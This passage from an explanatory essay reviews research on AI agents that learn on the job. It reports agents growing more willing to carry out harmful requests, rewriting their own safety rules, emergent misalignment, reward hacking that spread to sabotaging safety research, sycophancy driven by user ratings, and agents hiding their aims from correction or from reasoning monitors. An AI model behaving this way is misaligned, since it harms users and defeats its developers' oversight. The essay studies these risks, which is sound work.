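Such a sudden change is harder to catch than the slow decline that other researchers worry about. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that loses 1 per cent of its safe behaviour at every update, and so about 40 per cent after fifty (1 − 0.99^50). Comparing the system with its first version would catch this decline, but the customer-service agent would have passed such a comparison at round 50 and gone wrong within the next ten rounds.

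Harmless experience can make a system less safe, even without misleading feedback. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, had seven models practise on harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household, and save what they learned. All seven then carried out more harmful requests than before on each of three tests. The table shows the percentage carried out by four of the models on two of the tests.

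| Model | Web, before practice | Web, after | Household, before practice | Household, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 50.0 | 21.2 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 23.0 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 77.0 | 15.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 28.6 |

Zhao and colleagues think this happens because the saved experience is all about completing tasks, which makes an agent more likely to act when it should refuse. To check that longer prompts weren't the cause, they replaced the experience with equally long general instructions. GPT-4o then carried out 38 per cent of the harmful web requests, compared with 51 per cent when it used experience it had saved as it went along.

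This is much like a job in one respect, since people rarely have reason to refuse anything in an ordinary month at work. But the agents had no colleagues to correct them, and the longest runs lasted only about 800 steps.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks closer to office work. An assistant handles a fictional person's email, calendar, health records and money. In each of 48 sequences, it does five tasks from which it can learn by rewriting its instructions, memory procedures or tools. It then stops learning and does five tasks that test its safety, as does a copy that never learned. Across three recent models, the learning agents completed 47.2 per cent of these later tasks, against 35.7 per cent for the fixed copies, but they failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the fixed copies failed none.

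That contrast exaggerates the effect, because the researchers deliberately searched for tests that the fixed copy would pass. Across every version of a test they tried, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent) and the fixed copies failed 833 (24 per cent). Even this gap may overstate the effect, since the search kept revising tests until only the learning agent failed. In 242 of these attempts only the fixed copy failed, so learning also prevented some harm.

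Some of the failures resemble the reinterpreted rules that Herd described. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request instead of by default. Others gave themselves rules for "all future" tasks and then put these ahead of their original safety instructions.

### Narrow training that changed general behaviour

Learning that changes the weights could have wider effects than learning through notes and tools. Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe after training themselves on programming exercises the models had written, although the exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another agent, which had trained itself to use a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

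In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have learned what sort of assistant would secretly write insecure code, and to have become more like it.

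Betley's experiment is less like a job, because the researchers chose the examples and all of them were bad. But some jobs reward underhanded tactics. An employer who used the Pupil to sell people insurance they didn't need would give it thousands of bad examples within weeks, and the result suggests the effects might extend beyond selling insurance.

The damage can be easy to repair. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that fine-tuning on about 120 examples of good code brought such a model back to normal. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests also began to misbehave elsewhere, even trying to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. As in the security class, the reason for the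 behaviour seems to have mattered. This remedy would be harder to use on a learner at work, because the developer would have to know in advance which bad habits it would pick up.

### Rewards that come from users

A system that learns on the job needs feedback on how well it is doing, and customers are an obvious source. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed a version of this. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measures such as sales, exam results or heart rate. For a user who wants help with fitness, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the combination, which Silver and Sutton think could correct any misalignment.

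Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replied that this plan would produce an agent with no real concern for people. He distinguishes two ways that it could go wrong:

- In specification gaming, the reward favours something that nobody wanted. An agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for satisfaction could pressure the user into giving good ratings. Letting users adjust the combination doesn't help if every combination can be exploited.
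- In goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns its own sense of what is good, which differs from the reward in new situations. People do this when they refuse an addictive drug that their brains would find very rewarding. Some alcoholics even take a medicine to put themselves off drinking. This is admirable in a person, but a developer would worry about an agent that edited its own rewards.

Developers usually deal with both by watching what the agent does, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the correction and hide its aims. An agent like that could pass every retest.

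On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another reward that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

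OpenAI trained one model on ratings from many users, and it learned to flatter them, a mild case of specification gaming. The ratings came from real customers, as they would in a job. Because everybody got the same flattering model, complaints arrived within days. If each copy learned from its own customer, the person best placed to complain would often be enjoying the flattery.

GPT-4o also differs from the kind of AI Byrnes had in mind. He thinks the apparent kindness of today's language models is some evidence that they are safe to deal with, because they mostly imitate human text and so inherit human habits. He doesn't expect the same of agents that learn mainly through reinforcement learning.

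### Remedies that partly work

Researchers have tried to limit the damage in agents that learn from experience. Most of their methods help, but none fully restores the original behaviour without drawbacks.

| Remedy | Improvement | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent that its memories are only for reference (Shao and colleagues) | Refusals of harmful code rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, and harmful shortcuts fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent | The agent refused 99.4 per cent before it had memories |
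| Safety training after a model trains itself (Shao and colleagues) | Safe answers rose from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent | Still less safe than the original model |
| Saving refusals as well as successes (Zhao and colleagues) | Much smaller rise in harmful actions | The agent did worse on harmless tasks because it refused too much |
| A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning (Das and colleagues) | Stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs | Wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones |

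The monitor is promising, but Das and colleagues tested it on only one model, Kimi K2.5. It stopped about 90 per cent of the harm that came from changed instructions or memories, but only 55 per cent of the harm from changed tools, because the agent's reasoning can look innocent when the fault is inside the tool. The monitor also needs readable reasoning, and Grok 4.3, another model in the study, encrypts its reasoning.

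Repeatedly repairing a system may eventually make it misaligned. A Redwood Research post written with Westover and Khandelwal suggests this could happen when the alignment tests are unreliable and never change, even if the developer chooses each modification to improve the system's scores on them. Its main author doubts that this always happens. The concern is reasonable for a learner that needs a correction every month, since each repair would remove the faults that the tests detect and leave the others.

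### Whether a better learner would keep its values better

Sutskever told Patel that an AI's ability to learn human values and its ability to act on them are both fragile, and asked, "are these not all instances of unreliable generalization?" If they are, whatever lets a system learn a job from little practice might also help it keep its values in unfamiliar situations. But he called the question of what would follow from much better generalisation "still unanswerable".

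Several of the failures above fit his suggestion. An agent generalises badly when it learns from one happy customer that refunds are the goal, or when it tells a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. A sensible fifteen-year-old would make neither mistake. These agents learn poorly and rely on notes, so their failures may not be a good guide to what the Pupil would do.

His suggestion works less well when the reward is wrong. A system that pursues thumbs-up ratings and generalises well will find more reliable ways to get them. In Byrnes's terms, better generalisation should reduce goal misgeneralisation but not specification gaming.

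Better learning might also make Herd's problem worse. The child who became a vegetarian had not generalised badly, and may only have applied her kindness more consistently than her parents did. A very capable learner would probably find more such implications in its rules, including some its developer had not foreseen and would not welcome. Emergent misalignment is also hard to classify, because the model drew a broad conclusion from narrow evidence, which good learners do too.

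A simpler reply to the worry is that people usually keep their character while learning a trade. A trainee doesn't normally become less honest by learning bookkeeping. In 2000 the psychologists Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 long-term studies that compared people's rankings on personality traits several years apart. The correlation, which would be 1 if nobody's ranking had changed, was about 0.54 for people of college age, 0.64 at thirty and 0.74 after fifty. Character is fairly stable in adults but less so in the young, so a fifteen-year-old is a slightly awkward example for this argument.

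Work may affect people's conduct as well. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal (2014) had 128 employees of a large bank toss coins in private and report the results, with money for each winning toss. Those who had first answered questions about their jobs reported 58 per cent wins, while those asked about other things reported 52 per cent. Researchers who later repeated the experiment in other countries did not find the same effect, so it is unclear whether working in a bank makes people less honest.

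People may also keep their values for reasons that have little to do with how well they learn. Byrnes attributes most human kindness to innate social drives in the brain's reward system. Sutskever similarly told Patel in the same interview that he thinks evolution built in our concern for what others think of us. It did so reliably enough that even people with serious mental conditions tend to have this concern, though he knows of no good explanation of how. If this is right, a developer could copy the way people learn and still get a system without a conscience. Sutskever proposes building an AI that cares about sentient life, which would require working out how to give it such a drive.

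### What evidence would decide between them

If Sutskever is right, systems that learn faster and generalise better should change their values less when they have the same experience. Researchers could test this by giving months of simulated work to several systems that learn at different speeds, and to a copy of each that doesn't learn. Before and after the work, they would test both versions on harmful requests and on conflicts between what a customer wants and what is good for that customer. If the better learners' values changed at least as much as those of the worse learners, his suggestion would look doubtful.

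Existing results allow a crude version of this comparison. Zhao and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion weights. After practice, the share of harmful web requests they carried out rose by 12, 11, 14 and 14 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. For household requests, the share rose by 6, 9, 8 and 3 points. The larger models were not clearly better at keeping their values. In the 40 cases that Shao and colleagues wrote, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models, was the most prone to harmful shortcuts, though GPT-5 was the least prone. This is only weak evidence against Sutskever, since a larger model isn't necessarily a faster learner after release, and none of these models learns as people do.

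The simulated work should include some jobs where cheating the customer is profitable. If the better learners cheated more, that would support Byrnes. The researchers should also ask each system, before and after the work, to apply its rules to borderline cases, such as who counts as a person. Its answers to these could change even if it still refused the same harmful requests.

The work would have to last much longer than in earlier studies, since five tasks or 800 steps can't show the effects of six months in a job. The researchers would also need to run many copies of each system, because a chance encounter with one customer can change a copy that has behaved well for weeks. A company could do all this in its own offices before selling any.
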